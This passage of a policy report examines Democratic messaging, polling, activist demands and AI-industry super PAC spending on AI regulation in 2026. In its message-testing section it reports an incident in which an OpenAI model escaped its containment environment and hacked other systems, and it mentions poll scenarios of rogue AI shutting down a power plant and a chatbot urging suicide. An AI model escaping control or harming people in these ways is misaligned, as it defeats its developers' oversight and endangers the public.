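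The two openly populist messages about data centers ranked near the bottom. Blue Rose attributed this to their reliance on "abstract concepts like fairness and corruption". That explanation is hard to reconcile with the firm's other report, unless the results depend on how much a message offers voters. The populist video in that report promised a job, an income and a home, while the data center messages offered "common-sense guardrails" or simply a governor who would say no.

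The winning messages also contained some populism. The one on human oversight included a promise to "stop corporations from hiding behind algorithms". *Democrats Don't Have to Choose Between Populism and Abundance*, which used Blue Rose's percentiles to test messages about the cost of living, similarly reports that the best ones combined populism with concrete ways to bring prices down.

The table is less informative about safety framing. The messages about fraud and human oversight touch on misuse and control, but neither mentioned biological weapons, attacks on power grids or a model that its developer can't shut down, which are the dangers that SB 53 and the RAISE Act address. Blue Rose's figures therefore can't show whether a candidate for governor would do better with populism or with the case for frontier safety rules.

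### ITIF's criticism

ITIF, a technology policy think tank, criticized the Blue Rose report soon after it appeared, calling it "a Democratic Party messaging document" in *Polling as Propaganda*. That description is accurate, since the report ranks videos by how much they help Democrats, but it doesn't make the results wrong. A firm that advises campaigns has good reason to find out which messages work. It has less reason to publish the failures, and a reader who sees only one script out of more than 1,000 videos can't tell how typical it is.

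ITIF also objects to the questions, with good reason. The March question on workers asked respondents to choose between two policies, one with a drawback for technology companies and the other with a drawback for people losing their jobs. Respondents couldn't choose both policies or say that AI might raise wages. The 58% result is therefore weak evidence of support for any particular program to help displaced workers.

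The charge that Blue Rose primed its respondents with talk of a rigged economy is less convincing. The phrases about a stacked deck that ITIF quotes come from the report's summary, and nothing suggests that respondents read them. The December question offered "mostly fair for everyone" as an alternative. It was also in a different survey from the AI questions, so it can't have influenced the answers to them.

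ITIF also complains that Blue Rose led with the 69% who thought AI that is smarter than humans would be mostly harmful, and buried a balanced result in which 44% were optimistic about AI's future development and 41% were pessimistic. Both results are on the same slide, along with a third that ITIF leaves out, in which 18% were optimistic about AI's long-term impact on society and 39% were pessimistic.

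ITIF's strongest objection is that the sample script's forecast of losing 75% of jobs within five years has "no credible empirical basis". Even Sanders's staff, using ChatGPT, predicted fewer losses over ten years. If the video worked because viewers believed the forecast, a candidate who gave an honest one might not get the same result. Blue Rose could have settled this by also testing the script without the forecast.

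### Other research on messages

The Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public over AI risks, helped run one of the few tests to compare messages about safety with messages about inequality. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 messages on six themes and tested them on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, using maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four messages and asked which was most compelling and which was least. Respondents saw each message about three times, alongside different messages, and their choices were used to rank all 18.

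Messages about jobs came first, those about children second, and warnings about human extinction last overall. Inequality, the theme nearest to populism, also did badly, although it was popular with people aged 25 to 34. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about inequality, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Helping somebody build such a weapon is one of the main dangers in the state laws, so this result suggests that safety framing has some appeal and that people seem to have rejected extinction warnings in particular.

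The method can only rank messages against each other, so it doesn't show whether any of them would persuade people or move them to act. Trippenbach and colleagues also held focus groups, where people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw AI's threat to those jobs as a political matter. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

The research firm Engagious played scripts about AI risk to groups of liberal and conservative men and women, who turned a dial to show how they felt about each line. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of these tests. The script used in July 2026 based its case for catastrophic risk on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this case fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

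In August Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it and hacked others. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reported that a danger participants had dismissed as fearmongering in July now seemed real to them. A rival script promising longer lives, cheaper food and a tutor for every child did poorly because many participants didn't believe it.

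These findings come from focus groups, so they show how a few people reacted and can't be generalized to the electorate. The August script also changed in other ways, such as acknowledging that the danger sounded like science fiction and dropping a claim that AI makes people dumber. Still, the participants' reactions to the incident suggest that the extinction messages of 2025 failed partly because listeners had no example to connect them to.

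People also take catastrophic harm seriously when a pollster describes it concretely. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by the conservative Institute for Family Studies, Toscano and Stone (2026) asked when AI companies should face major penalties. Seventy percent of respondents favored penalties if a chatbot talked a depressed teenager into suicide, 70% if it gave instructions to a terrorist, and 69% if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant.

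The same survey tested populism without party labels by showing voters quotations without naming their sources. It found that 44% agreed with a passage from Hawley which said that AI was working to "install a rich and powerful elite", compared with 38% who agreed with Sam Altman about the benefits of faster science and 60% who agreed with Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI should cultivate moral discernment. The pope's statement is much easier to agree with, because almost nobody opposes moral discernment in building AI.

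Third Way, a center-left think tank, argued against both strong populism and strong warnings. It surveyed 1,000 registered voters in July 2026 with the polling firm GBAO. Whittaker (2026), in *Proceed with Caution*, reports that voters worried most about online predators, scams and misuse of their data, and much less about the pace of AI development. She concludes that voters want politicians to "manage AI, not stop it". But 84% supported safety standards for the most powerful models, and 83% supported standards for children's chatbots. Support for the chatbot standards was stronger, with 70% strongly in favor, compared with 58% for the standards on powerful models.

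Way to Win, a progressive donor group, used a private poll to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. It advised Democrats to lean into economic populism and "name villains", according to NOTUS's *A Progressive Donor Group Wants Democrats to Go Hard at Economic Populism*. Potts (2026), in *Bashing Trump Isn’t the Best Way to Win These Fickle Voters*, reported on a September 2026 survey of voters with little motivation to turn out, which suggested that attacking Trump was not the best way to win them. Way to Win's argument is about Democratic campaigns as a whole, and its poll compared populism with a conventional Democratic message, so the poll can't show that populism is a better argument than safety for regulating AI.

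Both groups recommended roughly what they already believed in. Third Way asked which concerns and policies people ranked highest, which favors moderate-sounding answers. Way to Win asked what beats the usual Democratic message, which is easy to beat in places where, by the group's own account, the party's brand hurts candidates.

### What message tests leave out

People in a message test have to watch the message, but outside a survey they may skip the ad, look at their phones or never see it. If a video moves viewers by 1.9 points but only one voter in five watches it, the effect on the whole electorate is about 0.4 points. The effect of political advertising also tends to fade, often within days or weeks, while most tests measure opinion a minute or two after the message ends.

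Most of these tests also don't include replies from opponents. A candidate who promises to tax AI companies will face ads saying that the tax would destroy jobs or help China. Polls on SB 1047 showed how far support could fall when people heard only the case against the bill. The Engagious groups did hear an opposing script, but its arguments were weak, and a well-funded campaign might produce stronger ones.

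The tests also measure different things, though strategists often quote them as if they measured the same thing. Blue Rose asks whether a message helps Democrats, which it could do without increasing support for frontier safety rules, perhaps by reminding voters that they dislike billionaires. Trippenbach and colleagues asked which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, and Engagious looked for arguments that made regulation acceptable. A senator trying to pass a bill and a consultant trying to win a House seat could reasonably choose different messages from the same research.

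People's stated intentions don't reliably predict what they do. The survey of 11,418 people described earlier also included an experiment in late 2024. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, showed some respondents a fictitious political statement about AI and the economy, then offered all respondents a choice of petitions. A pessimistic statement about jobs and working conditions raised demand for government intervention by 6.7 points. But nearly 43% of all respondents said they would sign a petition, and only about 3% did.

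The statements didn't generally make people more willing to act, and the optimistic and balanced ones reduced willingness to sign by about 3 points. Battiston and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why politicians had hesitated to campaign on AI. Their respondents answered before most of the events that brought AI into American politics, so the result may no longer hold.

### The dispute over strategy

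Democrats were still arguing about strategy as the midterms approached. In September, *'Smart Republicans Are Terrified'* (Winsor, 2026) argued that anger at technology companies was ideal material for Democrats, but that party leaders seemed reluctant to use it except against data centers. The New Republic made a similar complaint, citing a poll of 2,511 working-class voters. By the end of October, *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) was describing AI anxiety as a rallying cry for the next presidential race. In November, a Democratic group began work on an AI agenda for that race, according to ABC News (*Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda*, 2026).

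Supporters of populism argue that it makes an abstract danger vivid, because most people find it easier to picture a billionaire who doesn't care about the danger than a model escaping its developer's control. The research only partly supports this. In the Engagious groups, an account of a real event made the danger believable. The July script had used famous executives as witnesses rather than villains, and they failed to convince conservatives. But the August script began with jobs, data centers and harm to children before turning to catastrophic risk, so everyday grievances may help people to listen.

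Blue Rose's pooled experiments and Way to Win's poll give better support to the claim that populism wins votes, at least when it comes with a promise of jobs or lower prices. The 0.6-point effects in the data center test suggest that attacking technology companies isn't enough by itself.

People whose main concern is catastrophic risk have reason to be wary of populist arguments, because a campaign built on jobs and electricity bills can succeed without ever mentioning that risk, as the remedies in the Sanders staff report show. But in September 2026 Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to do so, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The sponsors combined the two framings when they described the ban's aim as stopping "AI oligarchs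 from building machines humans cannot control", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). To justify the ban, Sanders's office cited the use of AI to create new viruses and a security breach that OpenAI had taken nearly two weeks to discover. One senator's example doesn't prove that populists generally come to share safety concerns, but it shows that a populist can argue for safety too.

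Populist arguments may also lose Democrats the Republican votes they need to pass a law, though Blue Rose's surveys suggest that this depends on the argument.

| Statement in Blue Rose surveys | Harris voters agreeing | Trump voters agreeing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Things in America are rigged for the elite | 88% | 41% | 47 points |
| Technology companies should not make unlimited profits from AI and should pay for the jobs it eliminates | 64% | 46% | 18 points |
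| Helping workers who lose jobs to AI should come first, even if it limits companies' profits | 67% | 50% | 17 points |
| A small group of private technology companies should not decide alone how AI develops | 72% | 68% | 4 points |

Trump voters are far less likely than Harris voters to accept the general populist account of the American economy, but nearly as likely to say that AI companies shouldn't be left to make the decisions. The question about AI companies asked people to agree or disagree, which tends to raise agreement in both groups but wouldn't obviously hide a large gap between them. A Democrat who argues that outsiders should check the companies' work is therefore making an argument that many Republicans agree with, and loses some of that agreement by moving on to profits and taxes.

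Even on profits, voters don't divide completely by party. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* reports another Blue Rose survey in which more Trump voters favored sharing the products and profits of AI widely than favored private ownership. Naming Trump is probably a bigger problem. One of the two weak data center messages attacked him along with the billionaires, and a Republican senator could hardly repeat it. Hawley's speeches show that a politician on the right can make the anti-elite argument, but agreement among voters doesn't guarantee that other Republicans in Congress will follow him.

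The last objection is that populism produces rules that target the wrong things. A moratorium on data centers is relevant to safety because it would slow the growth of the computing power that frontier models need. But companies could still train models in their existing data centers without testing them or reporting incidents, and the moratorium would block a data center for hospital records as well as one for a frontier model. A robot tax would not stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon. In Third Way's poll, 65% supported a pause in data center construction until AI regulations were in place, but the pause ranked near the bottom of the policies tested.

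Sanders's ban on superintelligence targets the right danger but is extremely broad. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, covers any system that can match human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The best models already match people at many tasks, so a court could apply the ban to products now on sale. The bill would also pause all advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had written its rules. The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll found that most Democrats preferred guardrails to a temporary ban, so the bill goes further than many of the party's voters would choose.

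Populism doesn't have to lead to rules like these. A politician could use the same distrust of technology companies to argue for compulsory outside audits, which SB 53 lacks, by saying that billionaires shouldn't be trusted to assess their own companies. The message tests described here didn't compare that argument with a safety argument for the same audits. A useful experiment would describe the same bill to every respondent, vary only the argument for it, and measure support for both the bill and the candidate. It would also include an opponent's reply and measure support again a few weeks later.

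## What party activists, unions and donors asked for

Most Democratic voters take little part in politics between elections. A small number of party activists serve as convention delegates, run advocacy groups and unions, organize campaigns or give money. Demand Progress, which led a coalition against preemption in late 2025, counted more than 61,000 petition actions in its campaign. Even if each action came from a different Democrat, that is fewer than one for every thousand people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024.

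Candidates listen to activists because they need volunteers, donations and endorsements months before most voters know who is running. State parties can endorse in a primary, as California's did for Scott Wiener, and convention delegates vote on the national platform. Activists usually hold stronger views than other Democrats, since people often become active because they care a great deal about an issue. On AI, some groups wanted to stop data center construction, while some strategists worried about offending donors from the industry. Party insiders could therefore want either more or less regulation than voters did.

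### Who wanted what

| Group | Examples | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety organizations | Americans for Responsible Innovation, Future of Life Institute | Safety rules for frontier models; some also want a pause |
| Progressive opponents of corporate power | Demand Progress, Public Citizen | Strong state laws and less industry influence in politics |
| Unions | AFL-CIO | Regulation that protects workers, and union jobs building data centers |
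| Child safety groups | Common Sense Media | Protection of minors online, including by states |
| Local opponents of data centers | Residents and protesters in affected areas | Limits or moratoriums on construction |
| Moderates | New Democrat Coalition, Third Way | Rules that leave room for innovation |

Several of these groups are officially nonpartisan and lobby Republicans too, and they differ in how much detail they offer. In July 2025, just after President Trump released his AI action plan, the New Democrat Coalition, a group of moderate House Democrats, published a platform called "An Innovation Agenda". Axios' *Moderate Dems roll out AI strategy* (2025) reports that the platform embraced Trump's emphasis on innovation but differed on regulation and competition. Third Way released its own counter-plan that month.

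More than 80 labor, civil rights and other groups responded to Trump with a six-sentence "People's AI Action Plan". According to Semafor's *Left-leaning Third Way maps counter plan to Trump's AI agenda*, it put the needs of Americans ahead of Big Tech lobbyists but gave no specific policy guidance. The vagueness probably made it easier to sign, because a union worried about layoffs and a civil rights group worried about biased software can both object to lobbyists without agreeing on specific rules.

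### Allies against preemption, rivals over data centers

The fight over preemption united the groups because a ban on state AI laws threatened rules on hiring software, frontier models and chatbots for children. Nearly every group stood to lose something, and hundreds of organizations joined the coalitions against the ban.

The groups also borrowed each other's arguments. When Demand Progress published its poll on preemption, one campaigner told Common Dreams that voters were angry about "Big Tech's rogue AI telling teens to commit suicide". The remark combines a child safety argument with an attack on corporate power, and "rogue" hints at loss of control.

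Activists' views on preemption were close to those of ordinary Democrats, while party leaders such as Hakeem Jeffries hesitated. In the same poll, 70% of Democratic voters wanted their party's leaders in Congress to oppose a preemption bill, while 15% wanted them to support one. Demand Progress had a stake in the result, but slanted wording alone is unlikely to explain a 55-point margin.

The alliance may be harder to hold together against a narrower bill such as the FRONTIER Act, which would let states keep protecting minors. A child safety group could accept that bill more easily than an organization that had spent two years working for SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

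Data centers divide the groups more sharply. A moratorium on building them appeals to residents who fear higher electricity bills and to people who want to slow AI development, but it would also mean fewer jobs for construction workers. At the June 2026 convention of the AFL-CIO, the largest American labor federation, leaders of its 65 affiliated unions called for significant AI regulation. But Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) notes that unions also saw opportunities for their members to build data centers. Electricians and office workers have different reasons to care about AI, so a federation that represents both can agree more easily on rules for how employers use it than on whether to build data centers.

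Advocacy groups also disputed who should speak for the party. In January 2026, they complained to Jeffries in a letter that the leaders of his new House commission on AI had deep ties to Big Tech, according to Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026). The groups may have been right about the ties, but five months later the same leaders rejected the draft bill that would have suspended state laws on AI development.

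Progressives also disagreed about AI itself. In *At Netroots Nation, Progressives Divided on AI*, Jackson (2026) traces the argument to a February article about whether the left was "missing out" on the technology. In April, organizers debated the question at Take Back Tech, a conference in Atlanta for people generally opposed to the "tech oligarchy". Some argued for a "people's AI" outside Silicon Valley's control. The dispute continued in June at Netroots Nation, a large annual gathering of progressive activists.

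Supporters of a people's AI can work with AI safety organizations on outside audits of OpenAI, but they would disagree with activists who oppose all new data centers, because a people's AI would need data centers too.

### The Democratic National Committee and AI money

The activists' clearest complaint against the party's leaders was about money. Heer (2025) argued in *The Nation* article *Corporate Democrats Are Foolishly Surrendering the AI Fight* that voters wanted the party to get tough on the industry while its leaders let money guide them. Futurism (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that party strategists had advised Democrats running in the midterms not to antagonize pro-AI interests with more than $300 million to spend. The advice could reflect fear as much as greed, because the industry can run attack ads even against candidates who take none of its money.

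The Democratic National Committee (DNC), which governs the party between presidential conventions, took up the subject in New Orleans in April 2026. Zayed Kadir, a member from New York, submitted a resolution with 27 co-sponsors (number 10 in the DNC's *Proposed Resolutions for the Resolutions Committee on April 9, 2026*, 2026). The preamble said AI and cryptocurrency groups were running ads on unrelated issues, "misleading primary voters" about who was paying and why. It also said the two industries had large financial incentives to shape rules on labor, privacy and finance.

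The resolution's demands were milder than its complaints. It condemned "unregulated dark money" (political spending whose original donors stay hidden), encouraged candidates to state their positions on issues where outside groups were spending, and urged them to be "vigilant" about the source of money spent on their behalf. It didn't ask them to refuse money from the AI industry, and the clauses that would have committed the party to anything didn't mention AI.

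On April 9 the DNC's Resolutions Committee amended the text to remove its focus on particular industries and condemn special-interest spending in general, the Chicago Sun-Times (2026) reported. That day the committee also rejected a resolution naming the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), a pro-Israel lobby that had spent nearly $14 million in Illinois primaries. JTA's *DNC committee rejects resolution condemning pro-Israel lobby AIPAC specifically* reports that the committee advanced a broader resolution against dark money instead. The three-day meeting ended with a general condemnation of dark money, according to The New Arab's *Despite DNC failing to condemn AIPAC* (2026).

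The dispute over AIPAC may explain the change better than any sympathy for AI companies. Once a party names one kind of donor, it is harder to justify leaving out another, and naming AIPAC would have been far more divisive. The result was of little use to critics of the AI industry. AI-focused super PACs had spent $43.3 million on congressional races by June, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026), but super PACs have to report their donors, so a condemnation of dark money misses much of that spending.

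One of Kadir's co-sponsors was Larry Cohen, a board member of Our Revolution, which grew out of Bernie Sanders's 2016 presidential campaign. Cohen told Common Dreams that cryptocurrency money and AIPAC had "knocked out at least three or four people we were all supporting". Activists like Cohen feared that AI money could do the same. A separate DNC resolution against dark money in presidential primaries passed unanimously, which suggests that members readily agree on the principle when a resolution doesn't single out a particular source of money.

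The April agenda had 30 numbered resolutions, on subjects from public beaches to war with Iran, but none mentioned AI in its title. An earlier DNC effort on how campaigns should use AI had also failed. Democratic campaign organizations worried that the proposed guidelines would limit their use of the technology and put off donors with ties to the industry, according to Value the Markets' *Democrats wanted an agreement on using artificial intelligence. It went nowhere*. Some officials were annoyed that they had only a few days to agree.

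### The Hart poll of primary voters

Likely primary voters went further than the DNC. From October 26 to November 3, 2026, the polling firm Hart Research surveyed 3,011 people likely to vote in Democratic presidential primaries in the early states of South Carolina, Nevada, New Hampshire, New Mexico, Michigan and Virginia. Axios reported the results on November 16, and *美 민주 지지자들, 차기 대선 주자에 'AI 기업 거리두기' 요구* (박, 2026) summarized the Axios report in Korean.

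In the poll, 91% said the party's next presidential nominee should have a plan for AI policy, 88% wanted the nominee to promise to pass a comprehensive AI law in the first year in office, and 83% said the nominee should refuse campaign money from AI companies. A smaller share, 76%, thought states should keep the power to regulate AI alongside the federal government.

On November 7, four days after the midterms, Who Decides, a group that favors AI regulation, held the meeting in San Francisco where party officials, strategists, civic groups and unions saw these results. An organizer told Axios that voters in the early states would judge candidates on whether they had a plan and whether they could get it through Congress in their first year. The organizer also said participants left convinced that 2028 would be an "AI election".

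The poll doesn't establish that much, because it asked what people wanted from a nominee, not what would decide their vote. Sampling error is small, under 2 points for the whole sample, but the questions were easy to say yes to. Almost any Democrat would want a nominee to have a plan for a major new technology, and the 91% figure doesn't show what should be in it. Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence and Mark Kelly's fund for retraining workers would both count. The promise of a law in the first year was also easy to support, since respondents didn't have to rank it against a law on health care or housing.

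The question about money is more informative because it involves the nominee giving something up. But many Democrats would probably say the same of oil or drug companies, so it helps to compare AI money with money from other sources. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) describes an October poll in which voters found AI money more objectionable than AIPAC's. If that is right, the AI money the DNC was debating in April was even less popular with voters than the AIPAC money that started the argument.

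A pledge to refuse AI money would also do less than it seems to. Federal law already bars corporations from donating directly to candidates for federal office, so the pledge would mainly affect donations from executives, employees and company committees that pool employees' donations. A nominee can't refuse help from a super PAC, because it spends independently of the campaign. Unless the pledge made exceptions, it would treat Anthropic, which has supported some state safety rules, the same as companies that oppose them.

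The sample covers only Democrats who vote in presidential primaries, who follow politics more closely than other Democrats but far outnumber activists. Among them, 76% supported state powers, compared with the 61% of Democratic voters nationally who told Tavern Research in November 2025 that states should be able to exceed a federal minimum. Primary voters may care more about state laws, but a year of news about AI and the different wording could also explain the 15-point gap. Tavern offered a single national standard as the alternative, while Hart's question, as 박 reports it, offered no alternative.

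### The contest over the 2028 agenda

Parties don't usually write new platforms for midterm elections, as Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026) pointed out in August, so Democrats could wait until 2028 to adopt an official position on AI. Several organizations are trying to draft one for them before then.

Rob Flaherty, deputy manager of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, criticized the party early on for its lack of preparation. He warned in a February 2026 op-ed that telling people they had no say over a force reshaping their jobs and communities was "a recipe for backlash" (quoted in The New Civil Rights Movement's *Dems Ignoring ‘Biggest Political Issue’ of 2028 Race*, 2026). He and Karthik Ganapathy founded Tomorrow Together, which spent $6.5 million in the midterms on candidates who wanted more regulation.

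On November 13 the group announced a research program on how to talk with voters about AI, starting at $1.1 million. ABC News reported the announcement coincided with a Denver conference where Democrats were celebrating their midterm victories. Maddie Kriger, the group's chief program officer, said "more and worse AI incidents" were possible in the coming year and the group wanted to be ready for them. David Shor, whose firm's message tests favored populist arguments about AI, told the conference he was watching "the birth of a new political issue".

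Flaherty also claimed that voters hadn't known which party to trust on AI at the start of the election cycle, but that Trump's opposition to regulation had since given Democrats the lead. Political scientists call such an advantage issue ownership. Flaherty has an interest in saying that Democrats have it, and Republicans could still compete for it. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, who is widely expected to run for president again, has distanced himself from Trump's position.

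In July 2026, former officials of the Obama and Biden administrations launched a center-left project, the American Innovation Policy Forum, which planned to hold listening sessions around the country and take people's concerns about AI back to Washington, according to Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (2026). On the left, Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts had proposed in May to tax AI companies and data centers. Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI* (2026) described her as a key figure in shaping the party's approach to 2028.

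The likely presidential candidates were slower to commit themselves. In December 2025, Axios reported in *Democrats' divide over AI frames a debate for 2028* (2025) that they were already taking clashing positions, with some wanting the party to embrace AI to beat China and win data center jobs. But when Axios asked nearly 20 possible contenders in August 2026 whether they supported Sanders's call for AI executives to "stop building machines that humans cannot control", only one answered directly (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026).

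The tone changed on September 8, when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of racing toward superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Within a day, at least 22 elected officials had responded by calling for legislation, all but three of them Democrats, according to *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (The Big Picture and Beeton, 2026). Several of the officials were possible presidential candidates.

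| Possible contender | Position on AI |
|---|---|
| Gavin Newsom, governor of California | Signed SB 53 in 2025 and two more AI bills in September 2026; wants federal regulation |
| JB Pritzker, governor of Illinois | Immediate action by the industry and Washington |
| Chris Murphy, senator from Connecticut | Regulation that lets research continue safely |
| Ro Khanna, representative from California | A federal agency, and criminal penalties for releasing uncertified models |
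| Pete Buttigieg, former transportation secretary | Federal regulation like that of nuclear power and aviation |
| Mark Kelly, senator from Arizona | A fund for workers and infrastructure, with money from AI companies |
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, representative from New York | A moratorium on data centers |

Khanna's proposal goes well beyond the state laws, since it would make it a crime to release a model without official approval. Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047, which would have required yearly audits, has moved in the same direction, though not as far. The day after Coxon's resignation, he said he had strengthened California's guidelines for "independent assessments and audits of AI models".

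These were quick reactions to a post that had spread worldwide, and some of the candidates may never turn them into bills. Stokel-Walker's *Where the candidates stand on AI* (2026) counted Newsom, Ocasio-Cortez and Buttigieg among the leading possible Democratic candidates, along with Harris and Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia. In early December, contenders were still working out their positions, according to an NBC News report quoted in Political Wire's *Democratic Presidential Contenders Study Up On AI* (2026).

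A candidate who wants to keep all these groups together can comfortably support a new federal agency. AI safety organizations would get official checks on frontier models, opponents of corporate power would get a regulator to watch the companies, and construction unions would lose nothing. The candidate can't satisfy all of them on data centers. A moratorium on construction would take work from some union members, but a candidate who opposes one has to explain that decision to the people living next to the building sites.

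## Candidates known for AI safety laws: Alex Bores and Scott Wiener

In 2026, Democratic voters in Manhattan and San Francisco could vote for a congressional candidate who had written an AI safety law. Alex Bores lost his Manhattan primary by about 4 points, while Scott Wiener led his in San Francisco and went on to win the seat. These races are the most direct evidence on whether an AI safety record helps or hurts a Democrat, but neither isolates that effect, because both men's main rivals also wanted to regulate AI and people in the AI industry spent so much that their money became an issue in itself.

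### The super PAC networks

In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, the AI search company Perplexity and other backers launched the super PAC Leading the Future with more than $100 million (Rogelberg, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, 2026). A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections. According to Citation Needed's *Networks*, Leading the Future leads a group of committees that want a single federal framework to override stronger state rules on AI. The group works in Democratic races through a super PAC called Think Big and in Republican races through one called American Mission. It copied this structure from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network, and shares a strategist with it.

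Leading the Future says it doesn't oppose all regulation. Its co-founder Josh Vlasto told Axios that it would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". OpenAI has distanced itself from Brockman's donations, according to Gizmodo's *The New York Democratic Primaries Are Also a Battleground*, so calling the network's money OpenAI's is misleading.

In April 2026 the network announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). Two months later, an NPR report carried by WYSU (2026) put the amount raised by Leading the Future at just over $75 million. The higher figure probably includes pledges and money held by Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors.

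Brad Carson, a former Democratic representative from Oklahoma, formed Public First in the autumn of 2025 to oppose Leading the Future. Two super PACs are affiliated with Public First Action, a nonprofit that favors stronger safeguards and doesn't have to name its donors either. Jobs and Democracy PAC backs Democrats, and Defending Our Values, led by Chris Stewart, a former Republican representative from Utah, backs Republicans.

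Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million, but public records don't show whether any of it paid for campaign advertising. *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, says that the gift is legally restricted to education and public awareness. The gift could still have freed other money for elections. Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026), a page in an online tracker of federal filings, shows that the super PAC had raised $20.74 million by the end of September 2026. About 94% of that came from Public First Action and Public First, and the filings don't show who funded those two groups.

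Adam Kovacevich, who founded the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that both networks' spending was partly about "sending a signal to other politicians". In his account, Leading the Future was warning legislators not to regulate AI without the industry's input, and Public First Action was promising to support those who did. That would explain why the networks spent so much on one member of the New York State Assembly.

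### Bores in Manhattan

Bores entered the race for New York's 12th congressional district in October 2025, after Representative Jerry Nadler announced his retirement. The district, one of the richest in the country, covers Midtown Manhattan and the Upper West and Upper East Sides. Bores campaigned on the RAISE Act, promised similar national rules and proposed an "AI Dividend", which would pay people who lost their jobs to AI. He had worked for the data company Palantir for four years and says he quit over its work for the immigration agency ICE.

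Think Big began advertising against Bores in December. By early March it had spent $1.95 million, compared with about $600,000 from groups supporting him, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. It was too early to tell what effect the ads had, and the polls conflicted.

| | Bores | Micah Lasher | Jack Schlossberg | George Conway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
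| Public First Action's poll, March | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% |
| Leading the Future's poll, March | 11% | 6% | 23% | 13% |
| Conway campaign's poll, March | 11% | Not reported | 25% | Not reported |
| Primary result, June 23 | About 35% | About 39% | Distant third | Not among the top three |

Each sponsor had a reason to publish its poll. Public First Action wanted to show that Bores could win, and Leading the Future wanted to show that its ads were working. The Conway campaign agreed with Leading the Future about Bores, but it was running against him. Prediction markets already had Lasher well ahead, even though none of the three polls put him first.

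Bores depended on donations from outside the district. City & State (2026) found in February that 16% of the $2.2 million he had raised came from Manhattan. The figure was 68% for Lasher, another member of the State Assembly, and 41% for Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy. Many of Bores's donors worked in the industry he wanted to regulate. By early June, Anthropic employees had made 56 contributions worth $186,000, and employees of OpenAI, whose president was helping to defeat Bores, had made 21 worth $57,500, according to Transformer's *NY House District 12 Primary*.

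Shortly before the vote, Bores argued in *The Nation* that his defeat would have "a chilling effect" on officials across the country. He also claimed that Democratic leaders were already telling candidates in competitive races to avoid talking about AI. This claim fits reports that party strategists had advised candidates not to antagonize the industry.

Lasher won the primary on June 23. Nadler, his former employer, had endorsed him, as had Governor Kathy Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. In his concession speech, Bores said he hadn't entered the race "to make a point about AI" but that powerful people had decided to make an example of him. Lasher told "the two big AI companies" in his victory speech that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them.

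### How much the networks spent on Bores

News reports gave very different totals for spending for and against Bores. NOTUS reported about $13 million from Public First supporting him and $8 million from Leading the Future opposing him. Rogelberg reported $19 million for him and $8 million against, or $27 million in total, the figure in her headline. The day before the vote, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), a tracker critical of the industry's spending, had counted $18.9 million for both sides combined.

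The reported totals differ mostly because the reports came out at different times and counted different groups. Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), a federal filing from June 10, gives a running total of $3.94 million. By December 1, Transformer put the PAC's spending on Bores at $15.03 million, so almost three-quarters of the money appeared in filings after June 10. For Think Big, which opposed Bores, the *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) from the same day gives a total of $6.46 million, and Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) gives a final figure of $8.16 million. Any total published before the last filings would therefore have understated spending for Bores much more than spending against him.

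Several smaller groups also supported Bores. Transformer's early June figures include $1.9 million from You Can Push Back and about $580,000 from Dream NYC. Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures* also lists late advertising, including an estimated $285,000 from Guardrails Alliance.

| Group | Purpose | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Support Bores | $15.03 million | Transformer |
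| You Can Push Back | Support Bores | About $1.98 million | Transformer, Citation Needed |
| Dream NYC | Support Bores | $0.58 million | Transformer |
| Guardrails Alliance | Support Bores | About $0.29 million | Citation Needed |
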